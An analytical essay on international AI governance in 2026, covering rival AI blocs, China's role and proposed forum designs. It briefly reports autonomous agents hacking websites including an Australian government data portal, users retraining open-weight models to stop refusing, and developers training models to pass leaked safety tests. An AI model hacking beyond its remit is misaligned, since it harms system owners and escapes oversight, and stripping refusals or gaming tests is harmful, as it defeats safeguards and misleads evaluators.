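Let *v* be what a state would gain from a forum, *o* the value of its best alternative, and *c* the burden of the forum's conditions. If the state must choose between the forum and the alternative, it joins when *v* − *c* is at least *o*, so it will accept a burden of up to *v* − *o*. If it can have both, and neither reduces the value of the other, it joins when *v* + *o* − *c* is at least *o*. The *o* cancels out, so the state will accept a burden of up to *v*.

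Whether states may join both Pax Silica and WAICO is now disputed. Reuters obtained a draft letter written by the American State Department to the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026. The draft warns that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to Outlook Business. It does not name China, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it. Sytnik notes that WAICO's treaty contains no such rule.

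The following table applies the formula to three imaginary states, with arbitrary values.

| What the state mainly needs | Value of Pax Silica | Value of WAICO | Highest price for Pax Silica if it can join both | Highest price if it must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chips for large data centres | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Buyers for its minerals on both sides | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Training and free open-weight models | 2 | 3 | 2 | None: it chooses WAICO |

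If states were barred from joining both groups, Washington would lose leverage over the first two states and lose the third altogether. WAICO would give all three more bargaining power, because each could ask for compensation for giving it up. Washington might still prefer the rule, since it would deny China members and reduce the risk that sensitive technology passes from one group to the other. This reasoning also assumes that the two memberships provide different benefits. If both mainly offered training, a state that had one would concede little to get the other, with or without the rule.

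An alternative can also make existing members more generous, if they fear that the applicant would take it. A threat by India to join WAICO, China's new organisation, would hardly be credible to the G7. India has stayed out of WAICO and has a border dispute with China, which still blocks its entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India does belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia, but it was not among the nine states whose leaders issued that group's declaration on AI, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. India's stronger argument is the size of its market, which American companies don't want to lose.

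For South Africa, WAICO is a poor replacement for the G20 meetings the United States has closed to it this year. South Africa has a vote at WAICO in Shanghai, but no G7 or EU government is a member, so it can't use that vote to negotiate with them.

### Why Kazakhstan joined both sides

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO treaty three weeks later. It is the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories to have signed both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI argues that Kazakhstan did so because it needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. The country also has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, which it can offer in return. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference in July that no country should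 remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

Joining both is a form of insurance. The American order on Anthropic's models in June showed that a government can cut off foreign users within days. Outlook Business reports that Beijing has also been considering limits on overseas access to some of its advanced models. If each supplier had a one-in-five chance of cutting a customer off, and the two decided independently, a customer of both would have only a one-in-25 chance of losing access to both. But the decisions may not be independent. If Washington carries out the threat in its draft letter, joining the Chinese organisation will itself make an American cut-off more likely, and membership of both will protect a country much less. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* says Washington is already signalling that a country may not be able to stay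 in both.

Other countries have less reason to take that risk. The UAE would risk losing the chips for a five-gigawatt campus in return for training and open-weight models it could probably get anyway. South Korea is a military ally of the United States, and its memory chips go into American processors. Both countries belong to Pax Silica, and neither has joined WAICO. This fits Davis's argument that governments choose partners whose foreign policy is close to their own. But it is weak evidence that American pressure works, because South Korea joined Pax Silica before WAICO existed, and neither country has said publicly that pressure kept it out of WAICO.

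Brazil and Kenya have less to lose, since neither is in Pax Silica. Brazil can also keep its seat in GPAI, as can Senegal and Serbia, two other GPAI members that signed the WAICO treaty. Bangladesh's observer status is a less risky way to keep its options open, because it can watch how WAICO develops without Washington counting it as a member. Some of the pressure on these countries may also fade. China's ambassador to Washington has invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, and the two powers have been discussing how to warn each other about AI incidents.

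### Do the emerging powers form a bloc?

Diplomats often speak of the Global South as though it had one position on AI. The memberships of the five countries suggest otherwise.

| Country | G20 | BRICS | Network of AI safety institutes | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UAE | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
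| Kenya | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

No two of the five countries have joined the same set of bodies. BRICS has split, with Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa in WAICO, and India and the UAE in Pax Silica. Membership is only a rough guide to what a government wants, and five countries are a small sample. But the two newest bodies also offer the most technology, and the five countries have chosen between them.

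They agree more easily on general texts. All five endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. BRICS members also jointly supported South Africa's place in the G20, which requires no concessions from them and protects the seats several of them hold.

Emerging AI powers differ more over who should get access and on what terms. Modi asked that democracies get access, while Iran asked that everyone get it. The UAE got chips through its relationship with Washington, so a general right of access might reduce its advantage over its neighbours. Kenya needs money and trained staff before it could make much use of a right to run the largest models. South Korea sells parts to the companies that build these models and has less need of money or trained staff.

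These differences make it hard for one country to represent the others. If the G7 admitted India, it would gain a large democracy with a huge market, but India couldn't speak for Brazil on sovereignty or for Kenya on capacity, and neither would feel bound by a text just because India had accepted it. A single "Global South seat" would give a forum one more government's view and one more veto. Existing members can also offer India access to models, Kenya training and South Korea a place in technical work without agreeing to a common list of demands. The excluded countries would then each get more of what they want, and would have less reason to bargain together for a say over the rules.

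## Can rules for frontier models work without China?

Offers that might satisfy India, Kenya or South Korea would do little for China, which has its own frontier developers, its own chip industry and now its own AI organisation. China could also do more than any other outsider to make a rule ineffective. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column by a defence and technology adviser, describes China as the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Quartz, found that the two countries together have nine-tenths of the world's computing capacity.

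### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of general capability. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap is the time Chinese developers took to match an American score. The estimate doesn't account for what a model costs to run, how many people use it, or what companies have built but not released. It also predates most 2026 models, so it doesn't show whether the gap has since grown or shrunk.

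A model that is seven months behind on an average of many skills could be level with the leaders at breaking into computers, or much further behind. It can also do damage without being the world's best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, said in November that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

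Bessent also said that China was probably many years behind in chips. Its models could still be only months behind, because Chinese companies have been able to buy some American chips and rent others in data centres abroad.

The gap between American and Chinese models limits what a rule can achieve without China. Suppose American developers agree to withhold a model that can break into banks. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and publish whatever they build, anyone could have a similar model about seven months later. The rule would give banks useful time to repair their software, but it would not keep the capability out of circulation.

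### What a rule can do about open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It loses that control with an open-weight model, because users can retrain their own copies to stop refusing and the company can't take the copies back. A G7 government could forbid its own cloud companies to host such a model, but it could do little about someone running the model in a country without such a rule.

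Anyone with internet access can download Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, as The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) points out. The Indian Express columnist adds that these models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. American and European companies also publish open-weight models, so a rule among G7 states would address part of the problem.

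China would give up a source of diplomatic goodwill if it restricted these models. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for the group and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Beijing might still accept a narrow limit on the most dangerous models, since criminals could use them against Chinese banks as easily as American ones, but no agreement would recall the models that are already public.

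### The arguments for giving China a seat

British politicians argued about this before the first AI summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to Bletchley and said there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation, saying Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Sunak kept the invitation, and China endorsed the summit's declaration.

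The most obvious reason to include China is so that the rules cover its frontier models. The Indian Express columnist argues that a regime without China would become a Western club and provoke China to form a rival bloc with its own standards. But China founded its own AI organisation while it was a G20 member, so including it does not necessarily prevent a rival.

The need for warnings is a harder argument to rebut. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a breach isn't a deliberate attack. No third country can give that assurance, because only the government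 of the country the agents came from can find out what their developer intended. Opponents of giving China a seat can reply that the two governments could give each other these assurances over a hotline, without China having a say over the rules.

Advocates also hope that including China would weaken the incentive to race. The effect would depend on what a government gains by rushing. Suppose two governments each decide whether developers must finish safety tests before a release. Each gets a benefit of 3 if both require the tests and 1 if neither does, while a government that requires them alone gets 0.

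If a government that rushes alone gets 4, each government does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Talking won't change that unless the two can also detect and punish a rushed release. But if rushing alone brings only 2, because an accident would hurt the winner as well, each government prefers to test as long as it expects the other to test, and regular contact might be enough for both to do so.

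Bessent called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models, which suggests that Washington sees large gains from staying ahead. If he is right, a seat for China would do little to slow the race without some means of verification.

### The arguments for keeping China out

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a strategy of exclusion in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. It would then share the benefits with a growing number of countries in return for their support, until even its opponents were better off accepting its terms. At the Evian summit in June 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind similarly called for an American-led coalition to set international rules. The Next Web reports that Canada agreed. China had no seat at Evian, although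 President Macron telephoned Xi beforehand.

This strategy depends on China wanting something that only the coalition can supply. Chips are the main candidate, but they may be losing value as a bargaining tool. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is building its own chips. More powerful American chips would still be attractive, but President Trump has said he wants to sell China only older ones, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

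Some opponents of inclusion worry that safety talks would turn into talks on chips, with Beijing demanding looser controls in return for cooperation. Negotiators have avoided this so far. The United States kept export controls out of its September proposal for an alert system, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Beijing objected, but three days later Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). One episode can't prove that the two subjects will stay separate, particularly if the controls begin to hurt China more.

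Leaks are a more persistent problem. Anyone who reads the questions used to test whether a model can help make a pathogen also learns what such help looks like, and a developer who obtains them can train a model to pass. Yet even Bessent expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Standard's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Without sharing the questions, officials can discuss when to test a model, who should test it and how to report the result.

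China might also insist on weaker texts, given its objections at the G20 meeting in Asheville. But excluding it would still leave the United States as a large obstacle. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Governments can write a stronger text without either country, but it will cover few frontier developers. Twenty countries and the European Union recently called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, and neither the United States nor China signed.

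The remaining doubt is whether China would keep its promises. By METR's count, none of the three Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework as of March 2025. But the Chinese government has the means to make companies comply. It requires them to register algorithms and label synthetic content, and it has specific rules for generative AI, so it may be better able to carry out a promise than a government without such laws. Outsiders would still find it hard to check what happened inside a Chinese laboratory.

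### What happened when rivals wrote cyber norms together

Governments have tried before to agree on rules for a fast-moving technology with all the main rivals present. The UN first convened a Group of Governmental Experts on cyber security in 2004 and renewed it with different members every few years. In 2015, experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly then endorsed. The norms include not attacking other states' critical infrastructure or emergency response teams, and not knowingly letting others use a state's territory for wrongful acts online.

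In 2017 a new group of 25 states failed to agree on a report because its members were divided over how the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected that the proposed wording would legitimise military responses, while the American expert complained that some governments seemed to want no legal limits. In 2018 the General Assembly created a Russian-sponsored process open to every UN member and a smaller expert group backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021.

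Group size does not explain this record. The first group had only 15 states and also failed to produce a report, while the group that failed in 2017 and the one that succeeded in 2021 each had 25. The subject under discussion and relations between the rivals probably mattered more.

Agreement also did not determine how states behaved. In December 2015, less than six months after the experts finished, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied involvement. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in the networks of US critical infrastructure, and China denied the accusation.

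The wording makes such disputes hard to resolve. The norm on critical infrastructure covers activity by a state that damages the infrastructure and is "contrary to its obligations under international law". A state that has broken into a power company's systems and is waiting to act may not have damaged anything yet. The experts also could not agree on how the law applied.

The Indian Express columnist concludes that consensus norms are possible only when the principal adversaries take part, and that AI can't wait a decade for such norms. The warning about time seems right. The point about adversaries holds for the text of the norms, since Russia and China could easily have dismissed norms they hadn't accepted. But their acceptance did much more to give victims a standard to cite than to protect them. An AI principle that China has signed would probably work the same way unless the signatories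 also agreed on what counts as a breach and who investigates.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China can also deal with each other outside any forum. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. G20 leaders adopted a similar commitment two months later, which made it a norm for the whole group. The security company FireEye found fewer intrusions by groups based in China, but the decline had begun in 2014, so the effect of the Obama-Xi agreement is uncertain.

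The Biden administration held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. The current effort began two years later, when the two governments said they would work together on guardrails. Washington wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks (Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

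Trump and Xi then met in Washington. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), records two results:

- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November
- a communication channel for incidents

The Chinese foreign ministry described the results in similar terms, but used "AI" where the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

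Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. A vague definition of these incidents could give a government embarrassed by one of its companies an excuse to stay silent.

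By mid-November the channel was not working. People familiar with the talks said that communication still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The reported results on AI were modest:

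- Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this appears in no written statement.
- Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, and called for more communication about its safety risks.

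The military understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House put the 2024 understanding in writing. Neither government has explained how the new one would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to define a "major" operation and decide whether an officer's two-second approval of a machine's recommendation counts as human involvement.

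The reported results do not include a working alert system, but the leaders keep meeting and are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. The Brookings scholar Kyle Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but says Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. So chip controls, though they exclude China, may help make talks with it politically possible by preserving that confidence.

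A channel between two governments also excludes every other country, so it would not have warned Australia about the agents in its data portal. Australia has since agreed to hold its own dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, days after it signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

### Which tasks need China?

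A group can do a task without China if no Chinese developer or official can undo the result by staying out. The table applies this test to the main tasks.

| Task | Possible without China? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing American and European developers | Yes | Their own governments and boards can order it |
| Developing sensitive tests | Yes | A few institutes have the expertise, and secrecy helps |
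| Repairing software before attackers can exploit it | Yes | Repairs work whichever model the attacker uses |
| Protecting AI supply chains | Partly | Members can stop smuggling, but China refines most of the minerals |
| Warning of incidents that cross borders | Partly | Members can report only on their own developers |
| Keeping dangerous open-weight models unpublished | No | One release is enough |
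| Slowing the race between developers | No | A rival that carries on gives the others a reason to resume |
| Keeping humans in charge of military AI | No | Neither side will restrain itself for long alone |

Some of the work can be done without either China or a forum. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the White House and six American companies set dates for carrying out a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

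Supply-chain rules can work only partly without China. The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November can prosecute smugglers and guard their own ports. But China is the main refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard. For some years, the signatories will need Chinese cooperation to secure their supply of these minerals.

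The tasks that do need China require only its agreement, which it could give in the G20, at a summit or in a private deal with Washington, without joining the G7 or the network of safety institutes. A small group can also prepare for a Chinese refusal. If its members learn from restricted tests that a new model can break into banks' computer systems, they can start repairing software at once. The time they have before a similar model is free to download is roughly how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones.

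## Which designs for a wider forum have been proposed?

Nobody has published a complete plan for a wider forum on frontier AI. Proposals range from adding two countries to the G7 to creating a UN institution for all states. Most leave out something important, usually how members would make decisions or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

### A few more members, or a new core group

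*It's Time for the G9* (Klain, 2023) proposed the smallest enlargement, which would add South Korea and Australia to the G7. Ronald Klain, President Biden's former chief of staff, was concerned about competition with Russia and China, not AI, and wanted the main democratic market economies to plan together. He chose the two largest economies outside both the G7 and BRICS. He did not suggest changing how the group decides, so each new member would presumably get a veto.

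Two more vetoes would probably make consensus only slightly less likely. If each member independently accepts 95 per cent of drafts, the chance of consensus falls from 70 per cent with seven members to 63 per cent with nine. The G9 would also suit work on AI because, together with the EU, it would include every member of the network of AI safety institutes except Kenya and Singapore.

The G9 would add two rich American allies and leave out India, Brazil and the Gulf states. Klain expected this objection and replied that the group would have to show the Global South the benefits of its work on problems such as climate change and pandemics. Under a similar promise about AI, India would get some of the benefits of the G9's decisions without taking part in them.

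*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) would select countries mainly by capability. Its 30 authors include Duncan Snidal, who co-wrote the standard definition of informal organisations, and researchers from Beijing, Shanghai and Google DeepMind. Not all of the authors agree with every recommendation. They wrote the paper shortly before the Paris summit, fearing that the summits would lose their focus on the most capable systems.

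The paper proposes dividing the summit into two tracks. A core group would negotiate on the governance of advanced AI, while a much larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Countries could qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, their jurisdiction over leading developers, their concentration of talent or their regulation. The paper suggests 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if only states could be members.

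The core group would also run the summit series. Its members would bid to host and vote on the bids two years ahead, and hosting would rotate among regions where possible. Three successive hosts would coordinate a plan covering several years, and a small permanent staff would keep records and help with follow-up. Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits. Each host would still have the final say over what its summit produced, which would limit the core group's ability to hold a reluctant host to the plan.

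The criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. The list of possible members includes Spain but not Brazil, although neither has a frontier AI company and Brazil's Senate had just passed a bill to regulate AI. The list also omits Kenya and Saudi Arabia, though both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

Velasco and colleagues accept that outsiders may see the core group as elitist, but argue that a smaller group is more likely to reach results, that poorer countries already take part in global bodies dealing with AI more broadly, and that published criteria would give others a clear way to join. Such a route is less useful to Kenya than to a country that can afford to build an AI industry.

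The worry about focus proved justified at the New Delhi summit, but the proposed design might not have prevented the change, because the core group would have included the United States, which by then opposed new regulation.

### An American-led group that offers access

Two proposals from AI companies give the United States the leading role. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis asked leaders at the Evian lunch on 17 June to form a coalition that would shape international AI rules. The account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC, so the details are thin. ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* lists the tasks Amodei had in mind:

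- structured access to frontier models
- a framework for trade in chips and other critical components that excludes China
- joint responses to AI risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence

To join, a country seems to need both a democratic government and a willingness to keep China out of the supply chain. The published accounts don't describe a voting rule. The United States would probably decide the most important questions anyway, because it controls exports of the chips and models that other members would want.

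China would object, and some of the intended members might too. After the American order on Anthropic's models, President Macron warned that a country able to cut off access overnight would end up hurting its own companies. Structured access is presumably meant to address this concern by replacing sudden orders with agreed terms, but an informal coalition could not force the American government to keep to them.

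Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a different body at the same lunch and set it out in the Financial Times two weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum that would set safety standards and analyse models' capabilities and risks. Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part. According to Al Bayan's Arabic translation of the article, a state would become a member by following the forum's rules, and companies in member states would undergo regular audits and certification. In return they would get reliable access to advanced systems.

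Altman suggested starting with the countries at Evian, which were the G7 members and five guests (apparently Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea). Unlike the G9, his forum could give several emerging AI powers a part in writing the rules from the beginning. Médias24's *Sam Altman (OpenAI) au G7* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of public affairs, saw the members and guests converging on the idea and said the United States favoured it. But in September Washington asked the G20 not to create new bodies to oversee AI, so its support may have been limited.

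An OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* said Prime Minister Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. A forum on that model would have a permanent staff and peer review. Altman's entry test is closer to the model of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which requires states to follow its rules before they join.

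Enforcement is the main difficulty. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant, but outsiders see little of how a company trains a model. Altman replies that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology, as governments did when they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) early in the Cold War.

Altman's forum would also give countries an incentive to comply that many informal bodies lack, because a country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced models. But losing access to American models would not hurt the American companies that build them. Altman wanted the forum to protect these companies from commercial pressure to race, and it could do so only if the United States enforced the rules at home.

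OpenAI's position has also changed several times this year. In February, Altman told the New Delhi summit that the world might need something like the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May, Lehane said the company would support an American-led body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). After the Evian lunch in June, he spoke of a forum for democratic countries.

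In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a more technical plan, under which national AI safety institutes would develop common ways to measure capabilities, oversee automated research and classify incidents. The company was especially concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

Governments would decide for themselves whether to put these standards into law, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) explains. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* adds that the standards would not automatically create licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. The institutes could write the technical standards and Altman's forum could apply them. On its own, this plan is much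 weaker than the July proposal, which included audits and made access depend on following the rules.

### Would the companies write their own rules?

Critics of both company proposals fear that the firms would shape the rules meant to control them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that companies have a commercial interest in common standards because differing national rules split up their market. If the standards covered only technical questions, companies would get a uniform market and governments could claim to have acted, but effects on competition or on the people who depend on these systems might be ignored.

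Sam Altman told G7 leaders at Evian, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He said that technologists know a lot about AI but have no special wisdom about humanity, according to TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"*. Under his proposal, elected governments would make the rules with help from independent experts.

That is a reasonable division of work, but it gives much of the power to the people who settle details that ministers never see. Suppose governments require a company to show that its model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen. Whoever chooses the test questions and the passing score may have more influence than the minister who signed the requirement. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports Appia, a body that will turn general standards into practical criteria for assessors. Companies have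 knowledge that this work needs, but they also have a reason to prefer criteria their models already meet.

Brookings would accept the companies' offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. It cites FATF and the Basel Committee as models, although it wrongly dates the latter to after the 2008 crisis. The Basel example also shows the limits of these conditions, because American banks lobbied successfully for weaker rules at home even though only public officials sit on the committee. An AI forum could at least publish who drafted each test and pay its own experts, so that governments could check what the companies told them.

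### Designs that rely less on Washington

*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues for the think-tank group that advises the G7, proposes that governments build frontier models together. A partnership of "like-minded economies" would pool computing power, researchers and data. The partners would begin with a shared computing cluster for public-interest research, then move to joint funding and development once they had learned to work together.

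The paper doesn't define "like-minded" or set a voting rule. Some of its authors work at institutions in Brazil and South Africa, and it calls for the G7 to treat countries in the Global South as active partners, so the authors probably didn't intend to limit the partnership to G7 members. Finance ministries would probably object to the cost, especially if the shared models fell behind those of private companies. The authors reply that medium-sized economies otherwise have to choose between depending on a few suppliers and trying to do everything alone. A successful partnership would also add another frontier developer, which could intensify the race unless the partners held it to strict rules.

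Other proposals in the paper would be quicker to carry out. If G7 governments adopted the same minimum standards for the AI systems they buy, a company that ignored the standards would lose public contracts with all of them. The paper says developing economies should be able to meet these standards too. It also proposes adding common risk indicators and peer review to the Hiroshima Process, where companies now only report on themselves.

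The September statement by leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission was much more open (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified evaluators enough access, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

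Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the initiative with the Finnish president, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders who signed are an informal group, but the institution they call for would be a formal body if it had powers like the IAEA's. Verification would require inspectors to enter data centres or see confidential records, so states would probably need a treaty or new national laws.

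The statement has no entry test, and leaders of other countries can still sign it. The signatories include Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE, a better spread of emerging powers than the Paris Call attracted in November. But The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the statement appeared. Without the United States and China, an institution could verify very little frontier development.

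The statement's supporters can fairly reply that it was only an opening proposal. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore said governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement sets no thresholds and creates no agency, so governments would have to negotiate both. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says the statement may be a sign that medium-sized powers are beginning to coordinate.

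### Many forums instead of one

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) propose letting many forums continue, each with its own members and tasks, and strengthening the links between them, rather than putting most of the work into one body. Their model is the internet, where data can take another route when one connection fails. If the G20 could not agree on incident reporting, for example, the G7 or the safety institutes might still make progress.

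Coalitions would often start with a core group of members and then expand. Kerry and colleagues argue that rules for military AI have to start with the United States and China, because no wider agreement is possible without them. They expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and shallower agreements in forums with more varied members. Some forums would duplicate each other's work, but governments could learn from the different results.

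The paper also cites Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's value grows with the square of the number of connected points. That may be true for sharing information, but the number of pairs of governments that might disagree grows in the same way. A large network is therefore better suited to circulating test results than to negotiating a single text.

The strongest objection to this approach comes from Bioni and colleagues, who say that overlapping forums already produce inconsistent standards and strain the institutions involved, and that fragmentation can exclude many countries from important decisions. Kenya can't send experts to as many meetings as the United States can, and a company can point to whichever standard suits it best. Kerry and colleagues reply that AI is changing too fast for one institution to manage, and that duplication protects against failure. Their argument is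 persuasive for research on testing but less so for urgent warnings, because every government needs to know whom to call.

### The designs compared

The ratings below are judgements about how each design would probably work. None of the designs has operated long enough for anyone to measure its results.

| Design | Inclusion | Speed | Compliance | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G9 | Low: adds two rich democracies | High: only two more vetoes | Weak: reputation only | India, Brazil and China |
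| Two-track summit | Medium: about 16 in the core group, more in the other track | Medium: yearly summits with meetings between them | Modest: a small staff could follow up promises | States outside the core group |
| American-led coalition | Low to medium: democracies that accept its trade rules | High when Washington agrees | Strong over states that need access, weak over the United States | China; allies that fear dependence |
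| Altman's testing forum | Medium: about 12 founders, then states that follow the rules | Low at first: needs audits and staff | Potentially strong, if the United States enforces the rules at home | Critics of company influence; states wary of American control |
| Multinational partnership | Unclear: "like-minded" has no definition | Low: needs money and equipment | Good over shared models, limited over others | Finance ministries and rival developers |
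| September statement | High: open to any country | High for signing, low for building an institution | None yet | The United States, China and their developers |
| Network of forums | High in total, uneven in each forum | High for some tasks | Varies | States with few diplomats or experts |

### How a forum can limit the costs of size

Governments could make a large forum easier to run by combining several methods, such as letting a small group write the drafts. In a forum of 12, four governments could negotiate the wording. The other eight should be able to comment at fixed stages and would still decide whether to accept the text. The drafters should include a government likely to object, because the others may reject a text written by four close allies.

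A forum can also vary its members' obligations by capability, as Gilligan's argument about separate limits for each state suggests. For example, every member might have to report serious incidents, while only those that host developers of the most capable models would have to arrange independent tests before release. A country would take on the testing duty without a new negotiation when one of its developers crossed the capability threshold. The threshold would cause disputes, because developers just above it would have a reason to lobby for a higher one.

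Entry conditions reduce the risk of admitting a state that cannot do the forum's work or does not intend to. They work best when outsiders can check whether a state meets them. "Commitment to safe AI" is hard to verify, but a forum can easily find out whether a country has a testing institute and a law protecting confidential results. Publishing the conditions would make it easier to see when a member blocked an applicant for an unrelated reason.

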